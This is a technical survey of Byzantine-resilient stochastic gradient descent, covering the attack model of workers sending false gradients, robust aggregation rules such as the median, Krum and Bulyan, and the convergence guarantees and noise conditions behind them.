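# Robustness guarantees for Byzantine-resilient stochastic gradient descent: convergence, alignment with the true gradient, and exact recovery

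## Training with workers that may send false gradients

Byzantine-resilient stochastic gradient descent is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a model's parameters in small steps, each taken against an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the loss (a measure of the model's error) rises fastest. Estimating gradients takes most of the computing time, but the work is easy to divide. Each machine, or worker, handles a share of the data, and a central server combines what the workers send. Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier in 2012 (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*). In federated learning, a newer arrangement, the workers are the phones and computers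 of the people who own the data.

Failures become more common as more machines are used. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, a survey by Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), lists software faults, hardware faults, computation errors, network errors and deliberate attacks among the causes. Since the early 1980s, distributed computing has used the term "Byzantine" for the worst case, a machine that may do anything. Theorists like this model because a method that tolerates Byzantine workers also tolerates every milder fault.

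Authors use "Byzantine-resilient" for guarantees of very different strength. Some concern what training converges to, some the direction of each update, and some the exact recovery of the gradient. The basic setting is nearly the same for all of them.

### One round, and what the attacker may do

Write n for the number of workers, f for the most that may be Byzantine, and h = n − f for the number of honest ones. The model is a vector x of d real numbers, where d can run into the billions. In round t the server broadcasts xₜ. Each honest worker draws some data, computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ at xₜ and returns it; a Byzantine worker returns any vector it likes. The server then applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns n vectors into one, and takes a step of size γ:

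Rₜ = F(g₁, …, gₙ),  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γRₜ.

In ordinary distributed training, F is the average of the workers' gradients. The rounds are synchronous, so a worker gains nothing by staying silent. Blanchard and colleagues have the server replace the missing gradient with a zero vector. They also assume the server is reliable, because classical replication techniques can protect a single machine.

The attacker controls up to f workers and coordinates what they send. It knows the aggregation rule and sees the honest workers' vectors before choosing its own. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) assume a stronger attacker that also knows the server's random bits and may take over a different set of workers in each round. Averaging a random subset of the vectors is then no defence, because the attacker knows which subset the server will draw. The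 attacker cannot alter what honest workers send, and the server knows f but not which workers are Byzantine.

No method works in general once the number of Byzantine workers, f, reaches half of the n workers. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) includes this limit in its definitions. If half the workers send one vector and half send another, the server can't tell which half is honest, because swapping the honest and Byzantine workers would change the right answer but not the messages the server receives.

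If the server checked every gradient by recomputing it, it would do as much computation as the workers, which would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. In federated learning, the server can't recompute the gradients because it never holds the data. Blanchard and colleagues consider letting the machines vote on an update, but reject this because no machine can tell whether a proposed update came from real data.

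Looking for suspicious vectors helps only against crude attacks. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that false messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. Detection is even harder because the huge number of parameters leaves a vast space of possible attacks, as Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Gradients from an honest worker with unusual data can also look like false ones.

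### Why averaging fails

One Byzantine worker is enough to take over any rule that adds up the vectors with fixed non-zero weights. Blanchard and colleagues prove this in two lines. Let F(g₁, …, gₙ) = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ, let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector the attacker wants. Worker n sends

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substituting this into the sum cancels every term except U. The server could block the attack by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it could identify worker n as the source of the false gradient.

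In an example with five workers and two parameters, the four honest workers send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.1) and (1.0, 2.1). Their average, the honest mean, is (1, 2). The attacker wants the server to get the opposite, (−1, −2). With weights of 1/5, the formula gives 5·(−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18), so the attacker sends that vector. The server averages all five vectors and gets (−1, −2).

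### The median and its relatives

The vector (−9, −18) has so much influence because a vector's effect on the average grows with its distance from the others. Statisticians have long had estimators without this sensitivity to distance, and three of them appear throughout the field.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values at each coordinate. In the example, the first coordinates are −9, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, with median 1.0, and the second coordinates have median 2.0, so the result is (1.0, 2.0).

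For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server discards the largest and smallest β fraction of the values at each coordinate and averages the rest, where β is between 0 and 1/2. With β = 1/5, it drops one value at each end and obtains roughly (0.93, 1.97). If β is at least f/n, any Byzantine value left after trimming at a coordinate lies between two honest values there.

The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point y that minimises the sum of distances ‖y − g₁‖ + … + ‖y − gₙ‖. If the distances were squared, the minimiser would be the average. Without squares, each gᵢ contributes only a unit vector to the gradient of the sum at y, however far away it is, so (−9, −18) has the same influence as (−900, −1800) would in the same direction. In the example, the geometric median is exactly (1.0, 2.0).

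Chen and colleagues state the protection precisely. If a fraction of at least 1 − α of the vectors lies within distance r of some point, with α below 1/2, then the geometric median lies within

2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) · r

of that point. For one bad worker in five the factor is 8/3. At α = 0.45 it is 11, and it grows without limit as the bad fraction approaches one half. No exact method computes the geometric median efficiently, so in practice the server settles for an approximation, at the price of a small extra term in the bound.

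Krum, another well-known rule, returns one of the vectors it receives, chosen for its closeness to its neighbours.

All of these rules stop a single worker from dictating the result, but this does not show that training works. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), replacing the average with a robust rule does not by itself give provable robustness, because researchers have designed attacks that get past the standard rules. Resistance to Byzantine workers is also not enough for learning. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that always outputs zero, which Byzantine workers cannot affect but which learns nothing.

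### What one step achieves

A better test is whether a step lowers the loss. Let Q be the loss that the server wants to minimise and ∇Q its gradient. The usual starting assumption is that Q is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change too abruptly:

‖∇Q(x) − ∇Q(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Without something like this, the gradient at the current point would say little about how far it is safe to move. To use the assumption, write Q(y) − Q(x) as the integral, for s from 0 to 1, of the inner product ⟨∇Q(x + s(y − x)), y − x⟩. Replacing the gradient inside the integral by ∇Q(x) causes an error of at most Ls‖y − x‖² at each s, and these errors integrate to L/2 times ‖y − x‖². Hence

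Q(y) ≤ Q(x) + ⟨∇Q(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Now put in the server's step, y = xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γRₜ, and take the expectation given xₜ:

E[Q(xₜ₊₁)] ≤ Q(xₜ) − γ⟨∇Q(xₜ), E[Rₜ]⟩ + (Lγ²/2) E‖Rₜ‖².

This is the descent inequality, on which *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) bases its convergence theory. It holds however Rₜ was produced, even if some workers are Byzantine. The bound on progress depends on the inner product of the expected update with the true gradient, which should be large and positive, and on the expected squared length of the update, which should not be too large.

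Each can go wrong when Q(x) = ½‖x‖², for which L = 1 and the inequality is an equality. The example starts at x = (1, 2), where the gradient is also (1, 2) and the loss is 2.5, and uses γ = 0.1.

| Aggregate R | Inner product with ∇Q | Squared length | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the true gradient | 5 | 5 | −0.475 |
| (−1, −2), reversed | −5 | 5 | +0.525 |
| (2, −1), at a right angle | 0 | 5 | +0.025 |
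| (100, 200), right direction, too long | 500 | 50,000 | +200 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The update at a right angle to the gradient increases the loss even though its inner product with the gradient is zero, so a definition that requires only a non-negative inner product does not guarantee progress. The overlong update points in the ideal direction but increases the loss by far the most.

The first term is proportional to the step size γ and the second to γ². If the inner product is positive, a small enough step therefore makes the bound fall even when the update is too long, but no step size does so if the inner product is zero or negative. The server has to choose γ without knowing the true gradient, however, and an attacker that can make the aggregate arbitrarily long can make any chosen step size too large. A useful guarantee therefore has to control the aggregate's length as well as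 its direction.

### Which gradient is the true one

The inequality applies to any smooth Q, and authors choose different ones. Yin and colleagues, like Chen, Su and Xu, take Q to be the population loss, which is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that generated the data. Even if every worker is honest, they can only estimate its gradient, because the data are a finite sample.

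Allouah and colleagues instead minimise the honest workers' average loss, (1/h) times the sum of their losses Qᵢ. This objective excludes the data on Byzantine machines. If one of those machines held the only pictures of a rare animal, a method could meet its guarantee perfectly and still produce a model that never learned to recognise the animal.

In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the server tries to recover the sum of the gradients over a round's whole batch of data, including the Byzantine workers' share. Exact recovery is possible only because several workers compute each gradient.

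The average gradients for these objectives are close together when all data come from one distribution and the samples are large. They can be far apart if workers hold different kinds of data, so an error that is small when measured against one objective can be large when measured against another.

### Assumptions about the gradients and the loss

Most analyses require honest gradients to be unbiased, meaning that the expectation of gᵢ is ∇Qᵢ(x), the gradient of worker i's own loss. They also bound the gradient noise σ², the expected squared distance of gᵢ from that expectation, summed over all d coordinates. Blanchard and colleagues write this total as dσ². Averaging over a mini-batch of b independent examples divides σ² by b. Noise is independent across workers.

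With no Byzantine worker and identically distributed data, this is all it takes for averaging to succeed. The average of n gradients has the right expectation, and its expected squared length is at most ‖∇Q‖² + σ²/n. Insert both into the descent inequality with γ ≤ 1/L, add up T rounds, and

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2(Q(x₀) − Q*)/(γT) + Lγσ²/n,

where Q* is the lowest value of the loss. The noise term is proportional to γ, so taking γ proportional to 1/√T sends the whole right-hand side to zero. This is the standard that resilient methods try to match.

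Byzantine-resilient methods have trouble matching the convergence guarantee of ordinary SGD because an attacker can shift the expected value of the aggregate as well as its variance. If the expected aggregate is ∇Q + b for some bias b, its inner product with the true gradient ∇Q is at least ‖∇Q‖² − ‖∇Q‖·‖b‖. This lower bound is positive only when ‖∇Q‖ > ‖b‖. Near a stationary point, the gradient approaches zero but the bias may not. Smaller steps do not remove the bias, because it appears in the term that is linear in the step size γ.

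How large a bias the attacker can hide depends on how widely the honest vectors scatter. Early papers, those of Blanchard and of Yin and their colleagues among them, assume that all workers draw from the same distribution, so that noise is the only source of scatter. When the data differ, honest gradients disagree even without noise. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, argue that some limit on the disagreement is then unavoidable, because no server can distinguish a Byzantine worker from an honest one with an outlying loss. The usual limit is (G, B)-heterogeneity, which in terms of the honest average loss Q reads

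(1/h) Σᵢ ‖∇Qᵢ(x) − ∇Q(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q(x)‖², with the sum over honest workers.

Many papers set B = 0. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, object that this excludes even simple least-squares regression. For example, if two workers have the losses ½x² and (3/2)x², their gradients are x and 3x, and the mean is 2x. The average squared difference from the mean is x², which no constant G² can bound for all x. With B = ½, the condition holds with G = 0, as it should, because both workers have the same minimiser.

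The last common assumption concerns what a small gradient is worth. In general a stationary point need not be a good model; it may be a saddle point or a poor local minimum. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition excludes this by requiring, for some μ > 0,

‖∇Q(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(Q(x) − Q*) for all x.

Under this condition, a small gradient implies a loss near the minimum. Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, satisfy it. When the condition holds, gradients are exact and γ = 1/L, the descent inequality implies that each round multiplies the gap Q(x) − Q* by at most 1 − μ/L. Neural network losses are not guaranteed to satisfy the condition, so most theorems that cover them bound only the size of the gradient.

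A guarantee about one round bounds how far the aggregate can be from the mean of the honest workers' gradients, or from the direction of the true gradient, whatever the Byzantine workers send. A guarantee about the whole run covers whether the true gradients shrink during training, how fast, and down to what error floor. A guarantee about the final model bounds how far the returned parameters are from the best ones or, in the weaker form that Allouah and colleagues adopt, how large the gradient of the honest workers' average loss is at those parameters.

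## Krum: convergence in the limit under a noise condition

Blanchard and colleagues published Krum in 2017 with two guarantees. In a single round, the expected aggregate points roughly along the true gradient if the honest gradients are accurate enough. Over the whole run, the true gradient converges to zero if the honest gradients are accurate enough everywhere. The honest workers all draw from the same data source, so Q is the expected loss over that source, and every honest vector has expectation g = ∇Q(x).

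### The rule

A server that returns the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others can resist one Byzantine worker but not two. One of the two sends a vector so large that the average of all n vectors ends up far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The server then picks the average, because it minimises the sum of squared distances. The server could instead search all subsets of n − f vectors for the most tightly clustered one, but the number of subsets grows exponentially. With 25 workers, of which 11 may be Byzantine, there are 4,457,400 subsets.

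Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, compares each vector only with its nearest neighbours:

1. For each worker i, the server computes the squared distance from gᵢ to every other vector.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is worker i's score.
3. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several workers tie, the one with the lowest number wins.

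The computing time grows as n²(d + log n), which is quadratic in the number of workers but only linear in the number of parameters.

In the five-worker example, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The honest vectors score 0.06, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.05, and the attacker's vector (−9, −18) scores about 996, so Krum returns the fourth honest vector, (1.0, 2.1). If the attacker had sent (1.0, 2.05), Krum would have chosen that vector, with a score of 0.005, and it would have done no harm. Krum may well select a Byzantine worker's vector, but it is designed so that the selected vector lies close to honest ones.

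### Direction and length

Blanchard and colleagues define what they want from an aggregation rule as follows. Take an angle α with 0 ≤ α < π/2. Let the honest vectors be independent copies of a random vector G with expectation g, and let the f Byzantine vectors depend on them in any way. The rule is (α, f)-resilient if its output R satisfies two requirements:

- (i) ⟨E[R], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0;
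- (ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖R‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖ whose orders add up to r.

Part (i) is an inner-product condition that was in the original definition, before attacks that reverse the update drew attention to such conditions. It is stricter than requiring a non-negative inner product, because the inner product must be at least a fixed fraction of ‖g‖². In the descent inequality, part (i) bounds the term linear in the step size γ above by −γ(1 − sin α)‖∇Q‖². The r = 2 case of part (ii) bounds the γ² term, and the bounds on the third and fourth moments help show that the parameters stay bounded.

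The angle α limits how biased the aggregate may be. If E[R] lies within distance ρ of g, its inner product with g is at least ‖g‖² − ρ‖g‖. Setting sin α = ρ/‖g‖ gives part (i). To prove a rule resilient in direction, it is therefore enough to show that the distance between its expected output and g is less than ‖g‖.

Both parts concern averages over the randomness of the data, so a resilient rule can still return a vector that points the wrong way in some rounds. No rule can satisfy part (i) at a stationary point, because g = 0 there and the inner product is therefore zero.

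### How accurate the honest gradients must be

Proposition 1 of Blanchard and colleagues gives the conditions under which Krum qualifies. They are 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · σ < ‖g‖,

where

η(n, f)² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

The angle is then given by sin α = η(n, f)σ/‖g‖.

For 25 workers and f = 2, the bracket is 23 + (42 + 88)/19, or about 29.8, and η is about 7.7. For f = 11, the largest value the first condition permits, the bracket is 14 + (132 + 1573)/1 = 1719 and η is about 58.6, so the true gradient must be nearly 59 times as long as the typical error of an honest worker's estimate.

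Workers can reduce the error with larger mini-batches. When the true gradient has the same magnitude as the noise in a single example's gradient, each worker needs about 60 examples per round if f = 2 and about 3,400 if f = 11. Once training has shrunk the gradient to a tenth of that magnitude, each worker needs a hundred times as many.

The proof must handle the case where Krum returns a vector B from a Byzantine worker. At most f of B's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. This number is positive because 2f + 2 < n. Since Krum selected B, B's score is no higher than that of any honest worker i. The squared distances from B to its honest neighbours therefore sum to at most i's score.

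This is useful because Byzantine vectors can't inflate i's score. Of the other n − 1 vectors, n − f − 2 are neighbours of i and f + 1 are not. Only f workers are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour is honest, and it is at least as far from i as any neighbour. Each Byzantine neighbour of i is thus no farther away than some honest vector. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound i's score. The expected squared distance between two independent honest vectors is 2σ², and counting the terms gives η.

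The proof overcounts by adding up a bound for every worker that Krum might select, although Krum selects only one. As a result, even with f = 0 the formula gives η = √(2n), or about 7.1 for 25 workers. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller factor would be enough.

One step of the proof also needs correcting, because it assumes that the average of B's honest neighbours has expectation g. This can fail because the vectors themselves determine which workers are neighbours, and an attacker can place B among honest vectors that happen to lie to one side of g. The average of those neighbours has an expected squared distance from g of at most (n − f)σ²/(n − 2f − 2). With this bound the result still holds, but the constant rises from 7.7 to about 8.8 for f = 2 and from 58.6 to about 62.4 for f = 11.

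### Convergence in the limit

Proposition 2 turns the guarantee about each round into one about the whole run. Blanchard and colleagues assume five things:

- (i) Q is non-negative and has three continuous derivatives.
- (ii) The step sizes γₜ add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with γₜ = 1/t.
- (iii) Honest gradients are unbiased, and for r = 2, 3 and 4 there are constants Aᵣ and Bᵣ such that E‖G(x)‖ʳ ≤ Aᵣ + Bᵣ‖x‖ʳ.
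- (iv) For some fixed α < π/2, η(n, f) · σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ · sin α at every x, where σ(x) is the noise level at x.
- (v) Wherever ‖x‖² is at least some D, the gradient norm is at least some ε > 0, and the angle between x and ∇Q(x) is at most some β < π/2 − α.

Under these assumptions ∇Q(xₜ) converges to zero almost surely, which means with probability one.

Condition (v) keeps the parameters in a bounded region. Far from the origin, the gradient is within an angle β of the outward direction, and Krum's expected output is within an angle α of the gradient. Since α + β is less than a right angle, the average step leads back towards the origin. Summing the descent inequality over all rounds shows that Σₜ γₜ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² is finite. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so the gradient norm cannot stay above any positive constant. A further argument shows that the norm converges, so its limit must be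 zero.

Condition (iv) is the demanding one because the right-hand side is zero at a stationary point, so σ(x) must be zero there. Every honest worker must then compute the exact gradient at that point, whatever examples it draws.

Even estimating a mean violates this. Suppose the population has standard deviation 1 and the workers minimise the expected value of ½(x − z)², where z is drawn at random from the population. Each example's gradient, x − z, has standard deviation 1 at every x, while the size of the true gradient is the distance from x to the mean. With 25 workers and f = 2, condition (iv) fails at every x within 7.7 standard deviations of the mean. Batches of 100 reduce this distance to 0.77, but no finite batch size reduces it to zero.

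The condition can hold if one parameter vector fits every example perfectly. In regression with a single parameter, for instance, suppose each example has an input a from a standard normal distribution and an output of exactly ax*. The gradient is a²(x − x*), which has mean x − x* and standard deviation √2 · |x − x*|, so the noise shrinks in proportion to the gradient as x approaches x*. Condition (iv) then holds with batches of 120 examples when f = 2, and with batches of about 6,900 when f = 11. A large neural network may also fit all its training examples, but condition (iv) must hold at every x, and it fails at any saddle point where the gradients of individual examples cancel without being zero.

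*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls the vanishing noise assumption non-standard when discussing another robustness criterion that relies on it.

### The basin

Blanchard and colleagues interpret their theorem to mean that the parameters almost surely reach a basin in which ‖∇Q‖ ≤ ησ, not that they converge exactly. They write that Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice where the gradient norm is below ησ.

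This reading is more realistic than the theorem, but the theorem does not prove it. The proof uses condition (iv) at every x, and without it the argument breaks down inside the basin. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, later supplied a result of the right kind. They require the noise condition only where the gradient norm exceeds some threshold τ. For smooth losses with bounded gradients and step sizes γₜ = 1/√t, they bound the smallest expected squared gradient norm in the first T rounds by

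max{τ², O(log T/√T)}.

The τ² term is an error floor. If the noise level is the same everywhere, τ must be slightly above ησ, so the bound on the squared norm does not fall below about 60σ² for Krum with 25 workers and f = 2, or about 3,400σ² with f = 11. The bound also covers only the best round of the run, so it does not show that training stays in the basin after reaching it.

### What a limit leaves out

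Almost-sure convergence means that the gradient norm eventually falls below any given tolerance and stays there, but it does not bound how long this takes. One method might need a thousand rounds and another a billion, and both could satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also does not bound the error at the round where an engineer stops.

The convergence result also does not establish that the final model is good, since a stationary point may not be. Blanchard and colleagues defend this limitation by pointing out that proving convergence to a local minimum is generally hopeless for non-convex losses, even on a single machine.

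Roberts and Smyth (2022) supply the missing convergence rate in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their result applies to any aggregation rule that is (α, f)-resilient at every round with the same α. They assume L-smoothness instead of three derivatives and drop condition (v), a condition that excludes networks whose loss flattens out far from the origin. They also need only the second moment of the aggregate, whereas the original proof uses moments up to the fourth.

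With step sizes proportional to 1/tᵖ for some p between 1/2 and 1, they show that the smallest expected gradient norm in the first T rounds is of order T^(−(1−p)/2). As p approaches 1/2, this rate approaches T^(−1/4), the standard worst-case rate for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses. But the guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's, because it holds in expectation and only for the best round, or for a round that the server picks at random with suitable weights, whereas the original theorem covers the whole sequence with probability one.

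The new bound grows with the angle α, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − sin α). If noise pushes sin α up to 0.9, the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with a perfectly aligned aggregate. Because the bound shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/4), offsetting that factor of ten takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

Roberts and Smyth do not list condition (iv) among their assumptions, but they point out that proving that Krum or the geometric median is resilient in the first place requires a condition of the same kind.

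### Attacks on single coordinates

In the usual attack model, the attacker controls the whole vectors of at most f workers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, consider damage that can affect more workers, such as bits that flip on the way to the server. If the n vectors are the rows of a table with d columns, the attacker may change up to f entries in each column. The affected rows can differ between columns, so every worker's vector can contain a false value. A rule has dimensional (α, f)-resilience if it satisfies both parts of the 2017 definition under this stronger attack.

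Krum does not tolerate an attacker who can corrupt a different coordinate of each worker's vector. Suppose the attacker puts an enormous false value in the first coordinate of worker 1's vector, another in the second coordinate of worker 2's, and so on. Each coordinate then has at most one false value across the workers, but every vector contains one. Krum, like any rule that returns one of the vectors it receives, must therefore return a corrupted vector.

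The coordinate-wise median does have the property for any f below n/2, provided that √(n − f) · σ < ‖g‖. At each coordinate, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so its squared error is at most the largest honest squared error. Xie and colleagues bound this largest error by the sum of the squared errors of all honest workers, which gives the factor n − f. They also prove ordinary (α, f)-resilience for the geometric median.

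The table compares the constants that replace η(n, f) when there are 25 workers. The last rule averages the most tightly clustered subset of n − f vectors, which requires the computationally intensive search that Krum avoids. The rule's constant comes from the list that Guerraoui and colleagues compiled.

| Aggregation rule | Constant | f = 2 | f = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | η(n, f) | 7.7 | 58.6 |
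| Geometric median | 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) · √(n − f) | 10.5 | 34.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | √(n − f) | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | √8 · f/(n − f) | 0.25 | 2.2 |

These figures depend on the proofs as much as on the aggregation rules. For example, the constant for the coordinate-wise median falls as the number of Byzantine workers rises. This can't reflect the real difficulty of the problem, because the constant falls only because the proof sums the errors of fewer honest workers.

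Experiments by Xie and colleagues confirm that the constants do not predict how the rules rank in practice. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 20 workers. In one test, six workers sent the negative sum of all the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians settled at bad solutions. Krum was slower than averaging without an attack but reached the same accuracy, although its constant for this number of workers and attackers is about 14.4, compared with 3.7 for the coordinate-wise median.

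When the experimenters instead flipped bits in one of the 20 values at each of the first thousand coordinates, the ranking of the methods reversed. Training went well with the coordinate-wise median and with a variant that averages the values nearest to the median, but it got stuck with Krum, whatever value of f the server used.

Krum was also among the slowest rules when nobody attacked. It passes on a single worker's vector, so adding workers does not average away the noise the way it does in ordinary training. To recover some of this benefit, Blanchard and colleagues suggest averaging several selected vectors, a variant that other authors call MultiKrum.

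### Whether the noise condition holds in training

In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call σ/‖g‖ the variance-to-norm ratio. Krum's noise condition requires this ratio to be below 1/η(n, f), which is about 0.13 for 25 workers with f = 2 and 0.017 with f = 11. They describe checking this condition as the only existing way to verify resilience in theory. Testing the definition directly would mean considering every vector a Byzantine worker might send.

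The condition is much harder to satisfy when training must be private. Because gradients reveal information about the training examples, each worker in differentially private training adds random noise to its gradient, so that what it sends depends very little on any one example. Gaussian noise of variance s² per coordinate adds ds² to σ², and this term does not shrink near a stationary point. By smoothness, the gradient norm at x is at most L times the distance to the nearest stationary point, so the condition fails within a distance of η√d · s/L of such a point. The same argument applies to any aggregation rule whose condition has a positive constant in place of η.

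The noise required for a given level of privacy is inversely proportional to the batch size. Guerraoui and colleagues use this to show that Krum can pass the check only if the batch grows at least as fast as √(nd), which is about 158,000 for 25 workers and a billion parameters. For minimum-diameter averaging with a fixed share of Byzantine workers, √d is enough, but ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, would still need more than 5,000 examples per worker in every round.

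The experiments tested the prediction on a model with only 69 parameters that learns to detect phishing websites. Five of the 11 workers could be Byzantine, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging. With batches of 50, training withstood either the attacks or the privacy noise alone, but the two together visibly harmed it. With batches of 500, it withstood both together. These results only indirectly support the claim that noise helps the attacker, because the experiments tracked loss and accuracy, not the ratio itself.

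Results from larger experiments are more mixed. Guerraoui and colleagues, studying how to combine privacy with resilience, trained a network of 79,510 parameters to classify pictures of clothing. Across 2,295 runs, they varied the batch size, privacy level, attack and aggregation rule. With six Byzantine workers out of 15, the strongest privacy setting and the more damaging of two attacks, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500. The same network reaches 84–85% without privacy noise or attackers. In the settings where the attack mattered, matching the accuracy of private training without Byzantine workers required batches about twenty times as large.

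But they also saw training reach reasonable accuracy when it violated even the relaxed condition with the threshold τ. They offer two explanations. The first is that the condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary. The second is that known attacks are probably weaker than the worst case that the theory covers. If the second explanation is right, a better attack could still defeat training that had succeeded while violating the condition.

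## Bulyan: the argument that convergence is not enough

Krum's theorem concerns the size of the gradient, so it holds whether training ends at a good stationary point or a bad one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) argues that an attacker can exploit this. A neural network's loss has many stationary points, which does little harm in ordinary training because many of the local minima are about equally good. But an attacker could push the parameters into a region of useless models and let training converge there, without contradicting the theorem.

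The inner-product condition in (α, f)-resilience does not prevent such a push. Suppose the true gradient is (10, 0) and the expected aggregate is (10, 8). Their inner product is 100, the same as if the aggregate were correct, yet the parameters move almost as far along the second coordinate as along the first. The attacker can move any coordinate in which the loss is nearly flat without affecting the alignment.

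### Room in a million dimensions

The size of the error an attacker can introduce depends on the number of parameters, d. A unit cube in d dimensions has a diagonal of length √d, so two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate can be far apart when d is large. A rule that uses only Euclidean distance cannot distinguish them from two vectors that differ greatly in one coordinate.

Suppose a gradient has d = 1,000,000 coordinates and an honest gradient typically deviates from the true one by 0.01 in each. Its distance from the true gradient is then √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10, and two honest gradients are about √200, or 14.1, apart. The attacker submits the honest mean with an amount a added to one coordinate. With many workers, this false vector is about √(100 + a²) from each honest vector. For a = 10, it is as close to the honest vectors as they are to each other, although one coordinate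 is off by √d = 1,000 times the typical deviation.

Krum leaves attackers even more room, because the Byzantine workers can lower one another's scores by all sending the same vector. With 25 workers and f = 11, Krum scores each vector by summing 12 squared distances. For a Byzantine vector, ten of these are zero and the other two are about 100 + a² each. An honest vector scores about 12 × 200 = 2,400, so Krum selects the false vector for any a up to about 33.

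The attacker can do this without reading the honest workers' messages, by estimating the gradient from its own data and adding *a* to the estimate. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate doesn't help, because the attacker can then shift every coordinate at once.

### The procedure

El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy is Bulyan, named after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It builds on an existing aggregation rule A, such as Krum:

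1. The server applies A to the vectors it has received and picks the output. If A computes a new vector, the server picks the received vector closest to it.
2. It moves the chosen vector to a selected set and repeats the first step on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f vectors.
3. At each coordinate, it finds the median of the n − 2f selected values.
4. It averages the n − 4f values closest to that median, which gives one coordinate of the update.

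Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. The selected set then has at least 2f + 3 members, of which at most f are Byzantine, so the median at each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. The last step averages at least three values. With 25 workers, Bulyan tolerates at most five Byzantine workers, compared with 11 for Krum. The computing time still grows as n²d when A is Krum, because the server needs to compute the distances between vectors only once.

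A vector with one coordinate off by 33 may still be selected, but step 4 discards the false value. El Mhamdi and colleagues state that the expected difference between a coordinate of Bulyan's output and the same coordinate of any honest gradient is of order σ/√d, which is 10/1,000 = 0.01 in the example.

The Bulyan proof gets the factor 1/√d by dividing the total noise evenly among the coordinates. If most of the noise is in one coordinate, honest workers disagree there by about σ, and the attacker can shift the aggregate in that coordinate by about as much.

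The proof also includes the claim that every value in the final average lies between two honest ones, but this can be false. With n = 7 and f = 1, suppose the selected values at some coordinate are −2, −1, 0 and 0.1 from honest workers and 0.9 from the Byzantine one. The three closest to the median are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and their average of 0.33 exceeds all four honest values. The bound still holds with a larger constant, because the selected set always contains at least n − 4f honest values, so no value in the average can be farther from the median than the farthest honest one.

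The same argument repairs the claim that Bulyan inherits (α, f)-resilience from A. The original proof treats the output as an average of whole vectors, although Bulyan may average different workers at each coordinate. It also assumes that A always has enough vectors, but only 2f + 1 are left at the last selection and Krum needs 2f + 3. If we instead bound each coordinate's error by three times the largest honest error, Bulyan is resilient whenever 3√(n − f) · σ < ‖g‖, for any choice of A. For 39 workers and f = 9, the constant is 16.4, close to Krum's 18.3. Bulyan's convergence guarantee therefore still requires the noise to vanish at stationary points. Guerraoui and colleagues include it among the results that no longer apply once workers add any privacy noise.

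### Weak and strong resilience

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, give names to the two levels of protection. A rule has weak Byzantine resilience if training converges almost surely to a stationary point despite f Byzantine workers. For strong resilience, each coordinate of the aggregate R must also stay close to that of some honest gradient. The formal condition in the *Supplementary proofs* is that for every coordinate i there is an honest worker j with

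E|R[i] − gⱼ[i]| = O(1/√d).

The honest worker j can differ between coordinates. This formal definition contains only the closeness condition, whereas the main paper also requires convergence.

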